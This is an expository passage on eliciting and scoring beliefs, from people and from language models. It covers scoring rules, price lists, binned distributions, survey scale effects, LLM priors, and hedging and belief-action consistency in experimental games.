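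### Bad beliefs or bad choices

A model can make a costly decision because it has the probability wrong or because it chooses badly given the probability. To separate the two, Sun and colleagues compare three actions: the one the model took, the one that would be best given its reported belief, and the one that is best given the true probability. Total regret is the extra expected cost of the model's action over the best one, calculated with the true probability. It splits into two parts:

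- **Belief loss** is the extra cost of acting on the reported belief instead of the true probability.
- **The optimization residual** is the extra cost of the model's action over the action its report implies.

Suppose the true probability of a positive is 0.62, a false positive costs 7, and a false negative costs 3. The positive label has an expected cost of 0.38 × 7 = 2.66 and the negative label 0.62 × 3 = 1.86, so the negative label is better by 0.80. If the model reports 0.72 and picks the positive label, its regret of 0.80 is all belief loss. If it reports 0.62 and still picks the positive label, the 0.80 is all residual. If it reports 0.72 but picks the negative label, it has a belief loss of 0.80 and a residual of −0.80. In this last case it chose better than its report implied, which can happen if it used a different belief when choosing.

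The results below are for tables with five features. Regret at each threshold is divided by the largest regret possible there, then averaged over the nine thresholds.

| Model and reasoning setting | Total regret | Belief loss | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, none | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
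| GPT-5.5, none | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, high | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, minimal | 0.045 | 0.011 | 0.034 |
| Llama 4 Scout, thinking | 0.049 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
| Qwen 3.6, none | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.061 |

Turning reasoning off did not make the reported beliefs of GPT-5.5 or Flash Lite worse by this measure, but it made their choices much worse. For these models, a researcher who relied on choices alone would have learned less about the data in the prompt than one who asked for a number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well either way.

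The belief loss of the best models is harder to interpret, because the models weren't told that only the number of features matters. A model may instead look for past cases with exactly the same features. When two of five features are present, ten patterns share the 50 relevant cases, which leaves about five exact matches for each. Sun and colleagues recalculated regret using the frequency among exact matches as the correct probability. GPT-5.5's regret with medium reasoning fell from 0.021 to about zero, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's with high reasoning fell from 0.022 to about 0.003. These models seem to have read the tables accurately but used only the exact matches. The tables with no features or one feature are a cleaner test, since both calculations give the same answer. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning had no regret on those tables at any threshold.

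In a further test, GPT-5.5 could see the probability it had reported when it made its decision. In one version, it decided in the same conversation as its report, with the data still visible. In another, it received only the probability. The table shows how often its decisions matched the reported belief.

| Reasoning | Separate conversations | Same conversation | Probability only |
|---|---|---|---|
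| Medium | 98.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| None | 87.0% | 89.9% | 87.7% |

With reasoning, the few mismatches almost disappeared once the model was given the probability. It could use a probability well, so in separate conversations it had probably arrived at slightly different probabilities when reporting and when choosing. Without reasoning, about one decision in eight was still wrong even when the model had the probability and only needed to compare two expected costs. A lottery list would be easier in this respect, because the chooser only has to compare her credence with the chance printed in the row.

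Sun and colleagues don't assume that the reported probability is the model's true belief, and their prompts wouldn't justify doing so. The decision prompt tells the model to choose the label with the lower expected cost. This removes the need to guess the model's preferences, but it means the test partly measures how well the model follows instructions. The belief prompt always includes both the quadratic rule and the assurance about honesty, so we can't tell from the results whether either one affected the reports. The team also trained smaller models on beliefs, decisions or both, using a score based on squared error as one of the rewards.

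### Asking a model one row at a time

Giving a price list to a model requires several decisions that hardly arise with people. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) faced these decisions in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, which used price lists to measure attitudes to risk rather than beliefs. Their basic list offered a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens, an invented currency, and a sure amount that rose from 5 to 15 tokens from row to row. Each row appeared alone, with no hint that there were others, and each option came first half the time. The model answered every row 50 times.

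The matching test for a model has the same design, with a lottery in place of the sure amount. The team also fitted a smooth curve to the answers instead of demanding a single switch. For a belief list, the curve would be

Pr(lottery) = 1 / [1 + exp(−*β*₀ − *β*₁*τ*)].

The switch point is the chance at which the curve crosses one half, *τ* = −*β*₀/*β*₁. Nine rows with 50 answers each take 450 runs per event. The curve uses every answer, including the inconsistent ones, but the formula gives a number even for a model that answers at random or prefers worse lotteries. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore discard results where the model doesn't choose the sure amount more often as it increases. This removed the largest apparent shift in their experiment, 4.12 tokens for the small model Qwen3-8B.

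The temperature setting controls how much randomness the sampler adds. At 0, the sampler always takes the most likely token, so a model that gives the bet a 51% probability chooses it every time, just as a model that gives it 99% does. At 1, the setting that Mikaelson and colleagues used, the sampler follows the model's own probabilities, so repeated answers show how close the choice was.

Repeating the questions has limited value because most of the newest models switch abruptly, choosing one option every time in one row and the other every time in the next. GPT-5.6 Sol had an estimated switch point of 9.50 tokens, with an interval from 9.02 to 9.98. The estimate is the middle of the gap between the rows for 9 and 10 tokens, and another thousand answers would not narrow the gap. For such a model, adding rows works better. A first pass with nine rows finds the interval containing the switch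 point, and a second tries every whole percentage inside it, much as Holt and Smith's menu did. Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro often switched more gradually, as people do, so the fitted curve can locate their switch points between rows.

Whether the rows are shown together matters more. A model that sees all nine can settle on a probability of 63 percent and fill in the rows to match, so a single switch shows only that it can put numbers in order. When each row is asked in a fresh context, a single switch is evidence that the answers reflect something stable. In the token task, the format made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6, but it moved Claude Opus 5's switch point by 1.46 tokens, or about one and a half rows. Changing which option came first moved Opus 5's switch point by almost a full row. On the student's list, shifts of the same number of rows would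 be about fifteen and ten percentage points, respectively.

Balancing the order is not enough if the model sometimes refuses to answer. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one question about its own autonomy in 89 percent of runs when the gamble came first and in 1 percent when the sure option came first. If a researcher pooled the remaining answers, almost all of them would come from runs with the sure option first. Researchers should therefore count refusals separately for each row and order.

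Risk attitude can also move the switch point if the list compares the bet with a sure amount instead of a lottery for the same prize. Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.10 tokens when it chose for itself and at 7.98 when it chose on behalf of a person, although the chance of winning 20 tokens was one half both times. A researcher who estimated the model's credence by dividing the switch point by 20 would have gotten 0.46 in the first case and 0.40 in the second.

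## Eliciting a whole distribution with bins and balls

A scoring rule or price list for one event yields one probability, which is often too little for a quantity such as next year's inflation. Suppose two people both see a 50 percent chance of inflation above 3 percent. One is sure it will fall between 2.5 and 3.5 percent, while the other would not be surprised by −2 or 10 percent. A central bank needs to know how uncertain people are and how likely they think an extreme outcome is. Point forecasts wouldn't show this difference, since both people might answer 3 percent, so the bank has to find out how each person spreads her credence over all the possible values.

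### Three ways to ask

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks households for the percent chance that inflation will land in each of ten preset bins. Eight closed bins span −12 to 12 percent, with narrower bins near zero, and an open bin at each end covers everything outside that range.

People who find percentages awkward can place objects in the bins instead. The economists Adeline Delavande and Susann Rohwedder had survey respondents distribute 20 balls to show how uncertain they were about their future Social Security benefits. Statisticians who interview experts use the same idea, which they call the "roulette method". *Had enough of experts?* (Selby, Iwashita and colleagues, 2024) describes it as placing chips in bins to form a histogram. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) cites a finding by Goldstein and Rothschild that computing statistics from a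 distribution people have drawn gives more accurate results than asking them for those statistics directly.

In the third format, the experimenter fixes the probabilities and asks for the values. For example, a subject's 25th percentile for inflation is the rate she thinks inflation has a 25 percent chance of falling below. The experimenter can find such quantiles through the subject's choices, by repeatedly splitting a range into equal halves, or can ask for them directly. According to *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of clinical trials, quantiles depend less than chips do on the range and bins the interviewer chooses.

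Quantiles also allow a simple payment rule. Eyting and Schmidt (2019), in *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, asked for several predictions of the same quantity and deducted *a* points for each unit by which a prediction was too low and *b* for each unit by which it was too high. Raising the prediction *x* slightly reduces the deduction by *a* per unit if the outcome is above it and increases the deduction by *b* per unit if the outcome is below it. The subject should therefore choose *x* so that *a* · [1 − *F*(*x*)] = *b* · *F*(*x*), where *F*(*x*) is her credence that the outcome is at most *x*, which gives *F*(*x*) = *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, her best prediction is her 75th percentile, and she can find it without thinking about percentiles.

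In Eyting and Schmidt's laboratory experiment, preset bins produced distributions that were too narrow, while point predictions did not. But the point predictions were off-center for some questions, and uninformed participants were more accurate with bins. Eyting and Schmidt think the bin boundaries gave these participants hints.

### Twenty balls

Suppose a subject places 20 balls like this:

| Inflation next year | Balls | Reported probability |
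|---|---|---|
| Below 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0% to under 2% | 3 | 0.15 |
| 2% to under 4% | 9 | 0.45 |
| 4% to under 6% | 6 | 0.30 |
| 6% to under 8% | 2 | 0.10 |
| 8% or more | 0 | 0 |

If the experimenter counts each ball at the midpoint of its bin, the respondent's average forecast is 3.7 percent and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1.7 percentage points.

Each ball is worth 0.05, so she can't express a credence of 0.02. Her empty top bin may mean that she considers inflation of 8 percent impossible, that she gives it a chance of one in fifty, or that she never thought about it. She may even consider an empty bin just as likely as one with a ball in it. Suppose she has a credence of 0.02 in each of five bins, for a total of 0.10, or two balls. If her credences in the other bins are exact multiples of 0.05, she maximizes her expected score under the quadratic rule described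 below by putting one ball in each of any two of the five bins and leaving the other three empty.

More balls give a finer scale, but this only helps if subjects use the extra values. Language models often don't when they rate their own confidence from 0 to 100. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that most of their ratings fell on two or three values, such as 95 and 100.

### Scoring a histogram

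The quadratic rule extends easily to many bins. If the subject reports *r*₁, …, *r*ₖ and the outcome falls in bin *j*, her score is

*S* = 2*r*ⱼ − Σ *r*ᵢ².

With credences *p*ᵢ, she expects

2 Σ *p*ᵢ*r*ᵢ − Σ *r*ᵢ² = Σ *p*ᵢ² − Σ (*r*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)²,

which is highest when every report equals the credence. Putting everything in one bin scores 1 if it is the right bin and −1 if it is wrong. To avoid charging subjects for bad luck, Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions with Binary Lotteries*, paid $25 plus $25 times the score. On those terms, the subject with 20 balls would earn $39.38 if inflation were 3 percent, $21.88 if it were 7 percent and $16.88 if it were 9 percent.

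She would also earn $16.88 if inflation were −5 percent, because the score ignores how far away she was. The continuous ranked probability score takes distance into account. It compares *F*(*x*), her reported chance of a value up to *x*, with what happened, for every *x*:

CRPS = ∫ [*F*(*x*) − **1**{*x* ≥ *y*}]² d*x*,

where *y* is the outcome and the indicator **1** is 1 once *x* reaches it. This is the squared error for a single event, added up over every possible cutoff, so lower is better.

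Risk aversion distorts a histogram much less than a report about one event, according to Harrison and colleagues. It flattens the histogram, but at the levels of risk aversion that experimenters usually find, the effect is almost too small to see. The algebra explains why. A risk-averse subject's best report is

*r*ⱼ = *p*ⱼ*u*′ⱼ / Σ *p*ᵢ*u*′ᵢ,

where *u*′ⱼ is the value to her of one more dollar if the outcome falls in bin *j*. When she spreads her credence over many bins, they all pay similar amounts, so the *u*′ terms are nearly equal and cancel out. If the table above shows her true credences and she has square-root utility, her best report is about 0.17, 0.41, 0.30 and 0.12 in the four middle bins. No bin changes by as much as one ball. The protection disappears for someone who uses only two bins. The score then becomes the ordinary quadratic rule, and a credence of 0.8 again turns into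 a report of about 0.74.

Harrison and colleagues tested the prediction on 126 students, using the ball cage from their earlier experiment. Each student spread 100 tokens over ten bins to report beliefs about the share of red balls. About half earned money directly, and the others earned chances of winning a prize, which should make risk aversion irrelevant. The two groups' average reports differed by only 2.07 percentage points (*p* = 0.23). This agrees with the theory but is a weak test of it, because the theory also predicts that risk aversion leaves the average of a symmetric belief unchanged, so comparing averages would miss most of the flattening.

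### When the bins move the answer

The choice of bins can matter far more than the payment rule. Becker, Dürsch and Eife (2026), in *Measuring inflation expectations*, showed that shifting, compressing or widening the bins does the same to people's forecasts. The working-paper version, Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023), describes a US survey from December 2021, when inflation was about 7 percent. Its 1,301 respondents received a flat fee and saw one of 13 scales, about 100 people per scale. The table gives results for nine scales, with each bin's probability placed at its midpoint. Uncertainty is the standard deviation of each respondent's histogram, averaged across respondents.

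| Range of the closed bins | Average forecast | Average uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| −12% to 12% (New York Fed) | 5.9% | 3.8 points |
| *Shifted* | | |
| −24% to 0% | −0.5% | 3.4 |
| −16% to 8% | 4.6% | 4.1 |
| −8% to 16% | 6.8% | 4.2 |
| 0% to 24% | 8.3% | 4.1 |
| *Compressed or widened* | | |
| −3% to 3% | 2.7% | 1.1 |
| −6% to 6% | 4.8% | 2.2 |
| −24% to 24% | 6.8% | 7.6 |
| −48% to 48% | 11.8% | 11.1 |

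Some of this is arithmetic, because on the scale from −24 to 0 every positive inflation rate falls in the open top bin, and the researcher has to guess how far that bin extends. The probability that respondents gave to falling prices doesn't depend on that guess, but it also changed with the scale. It was 9 percent on the New York Fed's scale, 36 percent on the lowest scale and 3 percent on the highest.

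Wider bins made respondents look less certain, apparently because respondents used about six bins on average however wide the bins were. They also gave more probability to a range when the scale divided it into more bins. They put 13 percent of the probability on inflation between −2 and 2 percent when using the New York Fed's scale, and 20 percent when using a scale with extra bins near zero. Narrow central bins can therefore make the public look more confident of low inflation than it is. Education and financial literacy did little to reduce these effects.

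Becker and colleagues offer two explanations. Respondents may favor the middle of any scale and spread probability over its bins with little regard for their width. Or they may reasonably take the scale as a hint about which inflation rates the surveyor considers plausible. The point forecasts that respondents gave right afterward did not differ significantly between the shifted scales and the original, which suggests that the bins changed respondents' reports without changing their beliefs. As evidence for the second explanation, Becker and colleagues note that moving the scale down 12 points had a larger effect than moving it up 12. But that comparison relies on the scale with the troublesome open bin, and they found no such asymmetry for shifts of four points.

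Changing a survey's bins can make beliefs appear to change when they haven't. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) warns of this in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which halved the width of its bins for one price index in 2014. The Federal Reserve had announced an inflation target two years earlier, so a careless reader might attribute the narrower forecasts to the announcement rather than to the new bins.

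Keeping the old bins can be worse. In June 2022, with German inflation near 7 percent, the Bundesbank gave its usual scale, centered on zero, to 1,355 households and the same scale moved up by four points to another 1,376. Becker, Duersch and colleagues (2023), in *Households' Probabilistic Inflation Expectations in High-Inflation Regimes*, report the results:

| | Usual scale | Scale moved up 4 points |
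|---|---|---|
| Point forecast, asked beforehand | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| Average of the histogram | 6.6% | 7.2% |
| Probability in the open top bin | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Average gap between a household's point forecast and histogram | 2.2 points | 1.6 points |

The usual scale gave households who expected 8 percent or more only two bins to express that. Moving the scale brought their histograms closer to their own point forecasts, so part of the shift was a correction. But a pull toward the new center would also have raised the averages, and the trial can't fully separate the two effects. One remedy is to center each respondent's scale on her own point forecast, though answers on different scales are harder to compare.

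### Distributions from language models

The largest test of distributions elicited from language models does not use bins. In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate 178 averages and proportions from data on US salaries, startup funding and health. They defined many of the groups by random combinations of traits, such as adults with diabetes who take medication for depression and have high cholesterol, so that the answers were unlikely to appear in the models' training data. The models had to give each estimate as a prior, a distribution that expresses what someone believes before seeing the data. In one format, the model chose a normal, lognormal or beta distribution and gave its parameters. In another, it gave its 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. The format made no important difference to the quality of the priors for GPT-4o and o4-mini, the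 two models they compared.

They compared each prior with an estimate from a few randomly chosen data points, such as five patients. The results below are for o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

| Topic | Prior closer to the truth than 5 data points | Closer than 30 data points | Prior plus 5 data points closer than the 5 alone | CRPS relative to 5 data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 37% | 9% | 71% | 2.42 |
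| Startup funding | 51% | 51% | 70% | 1.01 |
| Health | 74% | 38% | 70% | 1.17 |

The prior was worth roughly five data points and usually improved an estimate when combined with real data, although all the models tended to guess too high. Their uncertainty was less useful. Their distributions were too narrow for startup funding and too wide for salaries, and a narrower distribution did not reliably mean a smaller error. Newer models may well do better, but the evidence from 2026 is not clearly encouraging. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), a model's prior beat the best classical method on four of six small-sample problems, a result that could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.69). Rewording the prompt changed the model's errors no more than repeating the same prompt did, so averaging over rewordings would not remove them.

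These tests measure how good a distribution is, not whether the model reported what it believed, since a model could honestly report a poor prior. Checking honesty requires inducing a belief, for example by giving the model a list of 100 past values and telling it that the next value will be drawn at random from the list.

### Written out or sampled

A researcher can also build a distribution by asking for a single answer many times, but it may look nothing like the distribution the model writes out. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked Llama-3.3-70B to choose among 300 destination airports for a traveler leaving Indianapolis. When they asked for one destination 300 times at a low temperature, the model named Chicago O'Hare every time. At a temperature of 1, it named O'Hare in 97 percent of runs and Chicago's other airport, Midway,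 in the rest. They then asked the model to write out probabilities for the destinations in a single answer, about twenty times at each temperature. These distributions covered 34 or 35 airports and were about as spread out as an even choice among 16 to 19 airports.

Part of the explanation is that the questions differ. A sensible respondent who is asked for one destination names the most likely one, as with the biased coin. But this can't be the whole explanation, because models also fail when the prompt explicitly asks for a random draw. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It answered A in all 200 runs. When they swapped the two probabilities, it switched to B, so the instruction did affect its answer.

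Jang and colleagues trace much of the failure to the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They tested OLMo-2, whose developers released every stage of its training, and measured the share of probability that would have to move for its answers to match the requested distribution. That share was 24 percent before the assistant training and rose at each stage, to 44 percent at the end. The frequencies of an assistant's answers therefore partly reflect how its developers trained it to respond.

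Written-out distributions were far more accurate in the same experiment, with an average error of 3 percent compared with at least 43 percent for every sampling prompt. This overstates their advantage, because the prompt included the correct distribution and the model only had to copy it. On opinion surveys, where the prompt did not include the correct distribution, writing it out still cut the error from 0.46 to 0.22. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models also did better when they wrote out the distribution, but models trained on records of human behavior tended to do better when sampled. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second on sampled distributions and last on written ones.

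The written-out distribution is closer to a credence than the sampled frequencies are, because it at least answers the question of how likely each value is. It is the model's reported belief, subject to the usual doubts about such reports. Sampled frequencies would match a credence only if the model answered by drawing at random from what it believes, which is neither a sensible way to answer nor one that assistant training encourages. A written distribution can still describe something other than the model's uncertainty about the answer. The airport probabilities may be the model's estimate of how often travelers in general choose each city, and the model may be quite certain of those frequencies.

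To test whether a model's written distribution guides its choices, a researcher can give the model price lists for several cutoffs, such as inflation above 4 percent, and compare the switch points with the written probabilities.

### Moving the bins on a model

The survey experiments suggest an equally simple test of whether a model's histogram depends on the scale.

1. Ask for a point forecast of inflation in a fresh context, with no bins.
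2. Ask for probabilities on the New York Fed's scale, again in a fresh context, with each probability attached to its bin's label.
3. Repeat this with the scale moved up and down by four points, with all bins half or twice as wide, and with one bin split in two.
4. List the bins from lowest to highest in half of the runs and from highest to lowest in the others.
5. Compare the probability of the same range, such as inflation below zero, across scales. This avoids any guess about the open bins.
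6. Run the same versions on the list of 100 past values, where the correct probabilities are known.

Among human respondents, moving the scale by four points moved the average inflation forecast by about one point in the United States and by 0.7 in Germany. If a model's answers about inflation move by a similar amount but its answers about the list stay correct, the model can use bins properly, and the scale affects its answers only when its information is vague.

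Telling the model that a computer picked the scale at random would help to separate the two explanations that Becker and colleagues could not. The model's answers should then stop moving with the scale if it had been using the scale as information, but should keep moving if it tends to fill the middle bins regardless. Asking the model to place 20 balls in the bins, instead of giving percentages, would show whether it uses the same number of bins however wide they are, as the survey respondents did.

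Nobody appears to have published this test. The closest experiment changed the order of the options but not their content. Joshi (2026), in *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite play a chess variant in which the opponent can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. The model had to divide its probability among the pieces that might hold that status. Listing the same pieces in a different order moved 18 percent of the probability on average, with a 95 percent interval from 12 to 24 percent. Part of that may be ordinary variation between runs, but a researcher who moved the bins without balancing their order could mistake a shift of this size for an effect of the scale.

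Andrews and Sarkar's stock-return questions come close to the version that splits a bin. In the case described earlier, the model gave the combined range more probability than its two parts together, whereas people usually err in the other direction. One case doesn't establish a pattern, but it is a reason not to assume that models share the human bias.

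## Belief reports beside another payoff: hedging, and play that contradicts the report

Experimenters usually ask for a subject's belief because they hope it will explain how she plays a game. She is then paid for both the game and her report, and both payments depend on the same event. If she dislikes risk, she can hedge, which means using one payment to insure the other.

### A prediction used as insurance

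Suppose a player earns $10 if her opponent cooperates and nothing if he does not. She also reports the probability that he will cooperate, and the quadratic rule pays her up to $10 for the report. Her credence is 0.5. If the prediction were her only task, she would report 0.5 however risk averse she was. With both payments, her total earnings look like this:

| Report | Total if he cooperates | Total if he defects | Average |
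|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $17.50 | $7.50 | $12.50 |
| 0.41 | $16.52 | $8.32 | $12.42 |
| 0.30 | $15.10 | $9.10 | $12.10 |
| 0 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |

As with the bonuses in Ouagadougou, a lower report insures her against the worse outcome. With square-root utility, her best report is about 0.41, which costs her only 8 cents on average.

Paying for the report with a chance at a $10 prize does not solve the problem, because she can now end up with $0, $10 or $20 from the game and the prize together, instead of one of only two amounts. The prize matters more to her when the game has paid nothing, so she wants better odds of winning it in that case. With square-root utility, her best report falls to about 0.29.

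Hedging can distort the action too. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010) point out in *Belief elicitation in experiments* that a cautious player may trust her partner only because a pessimistic prediction insures her against betrayal. She then appears more trusting in her action, and less trusting in her report, than she would if she did each task alone.

### Paying for one task at random

Blanco and colleagues' remedy is to toss a coin at the end and pay for either the game or the prediction, never both. If *p* is the player's credence and *S* the payment for her report, her expected utility is

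½ · [*p* · *u*(10) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(0)] + ½ · [*p* · *u*(*S*(*r*, 1)) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*S*(*r*, 0))].

The report *r* appears only in the second bracket, so she should choose it as if the prediction were her only task. In the example, she reports 0.5 again. The quadratic rule still distorts reports of other credences, so an experimenter who wants to remove both this distortion and hedging would combine the coin toss with the binarized rule. Doubling the payments keeps the average incentive for each task the same.

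The formula assumes that she values each task separately and then averages the two values, which an ambiguity-averse subject may not do.

### When people noticed the opportunity

Blanco and colleagues tested for hedging in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, a game in which researchers often ask about beliefs. The first mover either ends the game, giving both players 10 units, or cooperates. If she cooperates, the second mover either cooperates too, giving both players 14 units, or takes 17 and leaves her 7. Each student decided in both roles and guessed how many of the nine others in the session would cooperate as second movers. The experimenters paid 30 students for both tasks and another 30 for one task chosen at random.

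Hedgers should cooperate more often as first movers, or guess more pessimistically when they do. But 16 students cooperated when both tasks paid and 17 when only one did, and their guesses averaged 6.13 and 6.18, respectively. Nobody mentioned hedging in the questionnaire afterward. The groups were small, and the difference between the average guesses has a margin of error of about 1.1, based on the spread of the guesses, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The incentive to hedge was also weak, because a player with typical risk aversion would gain from hedging only if her credence fell in a narrow range.

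A second experiment, in Copenhagen, was designed to make the opportunity to hedge as obvious as possible. Two players each chose X or Y and earned money from the choice only if they chose differently, in which case the one who chose X earned 16 units and the other earned 14. Each also guessed the opponent's choice, on a scale that paid up to 15 units for a confident correct guess. A player who chose X and confidently guessed that the opponent would also choose X was certain to earn 15 or 16 units.

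| | Both tasks paid (40 players) | One task paid at random (74 players) |
|---|---|---|
| Made a choice and a confident guess that insured each other | 32.5% | 16.2% |
| Described the hedge in the questionnaire | 37.5% | 2.7% |
| Did both | 27.5% | 0% |

The difference in the first row is borderline significant (*p* = 0.048 or 0.058, depending on the test), but judging by the questionnaires, many players almost certainly noticed that they could hedge. Some of them chose not to. A few said they didn't mind the risk. Others expected most people to hedge by choosing X, so they chose Y, which means the payment scheme changed how they played even though they weren't hedging.

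Random payment did not stop everyone from hedging either. Four players in the second group, and six in other versions of the experiment, explained that they wanted to be right in exactly one task, whatever the opponent did. This guaranteed them a 50 percent chance of being paid, like the subject who bets on red in one list and on black in the other.

Hedging nearly disappeared when the experimenters added a safe guess that paid the same either way, even though hedging was still possible and better. People may stop looking once they find an easy way to avoid risk. If so, an experimenter can't predict hedging just by calculating how much it would benefit a risk-averse player. Blanco and colleagues recommend asking about a whole group of players instead of the subject's own opponent. This weakens the link between the two payments and probably makes the link harder to notice.

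### How often actions fit the stated belief

If a subject reports her belief accurately and acts on it, she should play a best response to the report, the action that earns the most on average if the report is right. Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, had 28 students in New York play a two-option game 60 times with the same partner. Before each round, the students wrote down the probability of each move by the partner. They could earn at most $6 from these predictions, compared with about $15 from the game, so the prediction payoff gave them little reason to change how they played. Their moves were best responses to their stated beliefs 75 percent of the time, but were best responses to the average of the partner's past moves only about 55 percent of the time. Yet that average predicted the partner's moves slightly better than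 the stated beliefs did, at least by the quadratic score.

Costa-Gomes and Weizsacker (2008), in *Stated beliefs and play in normal-form games*, found much less agreement. Their subjects played 14 three-option games once each and failed to best-respond to their own stated beliefs in almost half of them. Rey-Biel (2009), in *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, also used three-option games played once, and found that subjects best-responded in 67.2 percent of cases. Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, report best-response rates of 52 to 89 percent from seven earlier studies and 68.4 percent in their own four-option task.

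These rates are hard to compare because a subject who picks at random would agree with her report half the time in a two-option game but a quarter of the time in a four-option game. The last column below adjusts for this by giving the share of choices that would have to follow the stated belief if all the others were random.

| Experiment | Options | Best responses | Expected from random choice | Share following the belief |
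|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 60 rounds with one partner | 2 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 14 games played once | 3 | 52% | 33% | 28% |
| 10 games played once | 3 | 67% | 33% | 51% |
| 24 games against past players | 4 | 68% | 25% | 58% |

On this measure, the New York result is no better than Rey-Biel's, though its raw rate is higher.

### Why reports and actions come apart

Part of the disagreement may be noise. Goeree and Louis (2018), in *M Equilibrium*, assume that players choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. Mistakes cost little in the New York game. A player in the first role who thought her partner equally likely to make either move lost only 2.5 cents on average by choosing the worse option. But Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker allowed for noise in a statistical model and still rejected the hypothesis that actions and reports came from the same beliefs. The reports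 showed deeper strategic thinking than the actions. In the working-paper version, *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, they suggest that subjects paid more attention to the opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when playing.

The question itself may therefore lead a subject to form a belief that she did not have when she chose. Nyarko and Schotter also consider the reverse, that subjects choose an action by some other method and then state a belief to justify it. Wolff and Folli propose something in between. A football fan might put her team's chance of winning at 60 percent in conversation and at 33 percent on the way home, after thinking again about an injured player. In their model, she holds a spread of possible beliefs and draws a new one from it each time she needs one. If a draw favors the wrong one of two actions with probability *ε*, her action and report agree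 with probability

*ε*² + (1 − *ε*)².

With *ε* = 0.2, that is 68 percent, even though each answer fits the belief behind it. Wolff and Folli developed the model after their main experiment failed to show the effect they expected, so its good fit to that experiment is weak support. In a more convincing later test, they asked participants for the same probabilities again after seven seconds, with no new information. Participants often gave different answers, and the model predicted when they would.

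Concern for others could also explain some of the mismatch. A player may expect her partner to cooperate and still choose an action that earns her less, because it earns the partner more. Rey-Biel's earlier version, *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games*, limits this motive by using games in which the two payoffs always add up to £12. If a player earns *x* and values each pound for the other player at *w* pounds of her own, her total satisfaction is

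*x* + *w*(12 − *x*) = 12*w* + (1 − *w*)*x*.

As long as *w* is below 1, she does best by maximizing her own earnings. In Wolff and Folli's list, actions fit beliefs in 69 percent of cases when the total is fixed, as it is here, and in 65 percent when it is not. Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, also found that actions fit beliefs better with a fixed total, in a game where players take turns either taking the larger share of a pot or passing it on. Concern for others may therefore play a part, but it leaves most of the gap in Rey-Biel's games unexplained.

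### How asking can change play

Asking a player about her opponent can make her think about him instead of repeating whatever worked last time. She may also feel obliged to act on the belief she states. Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, found that asking changed play in a repeated game of matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. It affected only the player whose possible payoffs were very unequal. Nyarko and Schotter compared groups with and without belief questions and found no sign that asking made players rely more on their stated beliefs. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found mostly insignificant effects on later actions.

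Paying for belief reports may also influence play, because partners who meet repeatedly could tacitly agree on predictable moves to earn more from their predictions. Nyarko and Schotter kept the prediction payments small for this reason and found no evidence of such coordination. An experimenter can also prevent the belief question from affecting the action by collecting the action before mentioning beliefs, as Rey-Biel did in some sessions, but subjects may then state beliefs that justify what they have already done.

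### Questions an experimenter can pay for

A coin toss between two payments is not enough when the belief question depends on what the subject chose. Suppose a student assigns credences of 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0 to the four answers to a multiple-choice question. A correct answer pays $2. The experimenter also asks how likely her answer is to be right, and rewards her report with a chance at an $8 prize under the binarized rule. A coin toss decides which of the two tasks is paid.

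If she picks the most likely answer and honestly reports 0.4, she has a 76 percent chance of winning the prize when the report counts, and expects $3.44 overall. If she picks the answer she knows is wrong and reports 0, she is certain to win the prize when the report counts, and expects $4.00 overall. Paying for the belief report therefore gives her a reason to answer incorrectly on purpose.

*Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026) identifies which questions avoid this problem. Honesty must be the only best report, and the best action must be the same as it would have been without the question. Matching meets both conditions in the student's case. Her chance of the prize is then (1 + *q*²)/2, where *q* is her credence that her answer is right, so both payments favor the answer she thinks most likely.

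More generally, write *u*(*a*, *θ*) for what action *a* earns when the true state of the world is *θ*. An experimenter can always pay for an honest expectation of

*u*(*a*, *θ*) + *d*(*θ*),

whatever the function *d*, because *d* does not depend on the action and so does not affect which action is best. Rescaling the question does no harm. A question about the subject's expected earnings has this form, with *d* equal to zero. So does a question about her expected regret, the amount by which her action will fall short of the best one in hindsight, because the best possible payoff depends only on the state.

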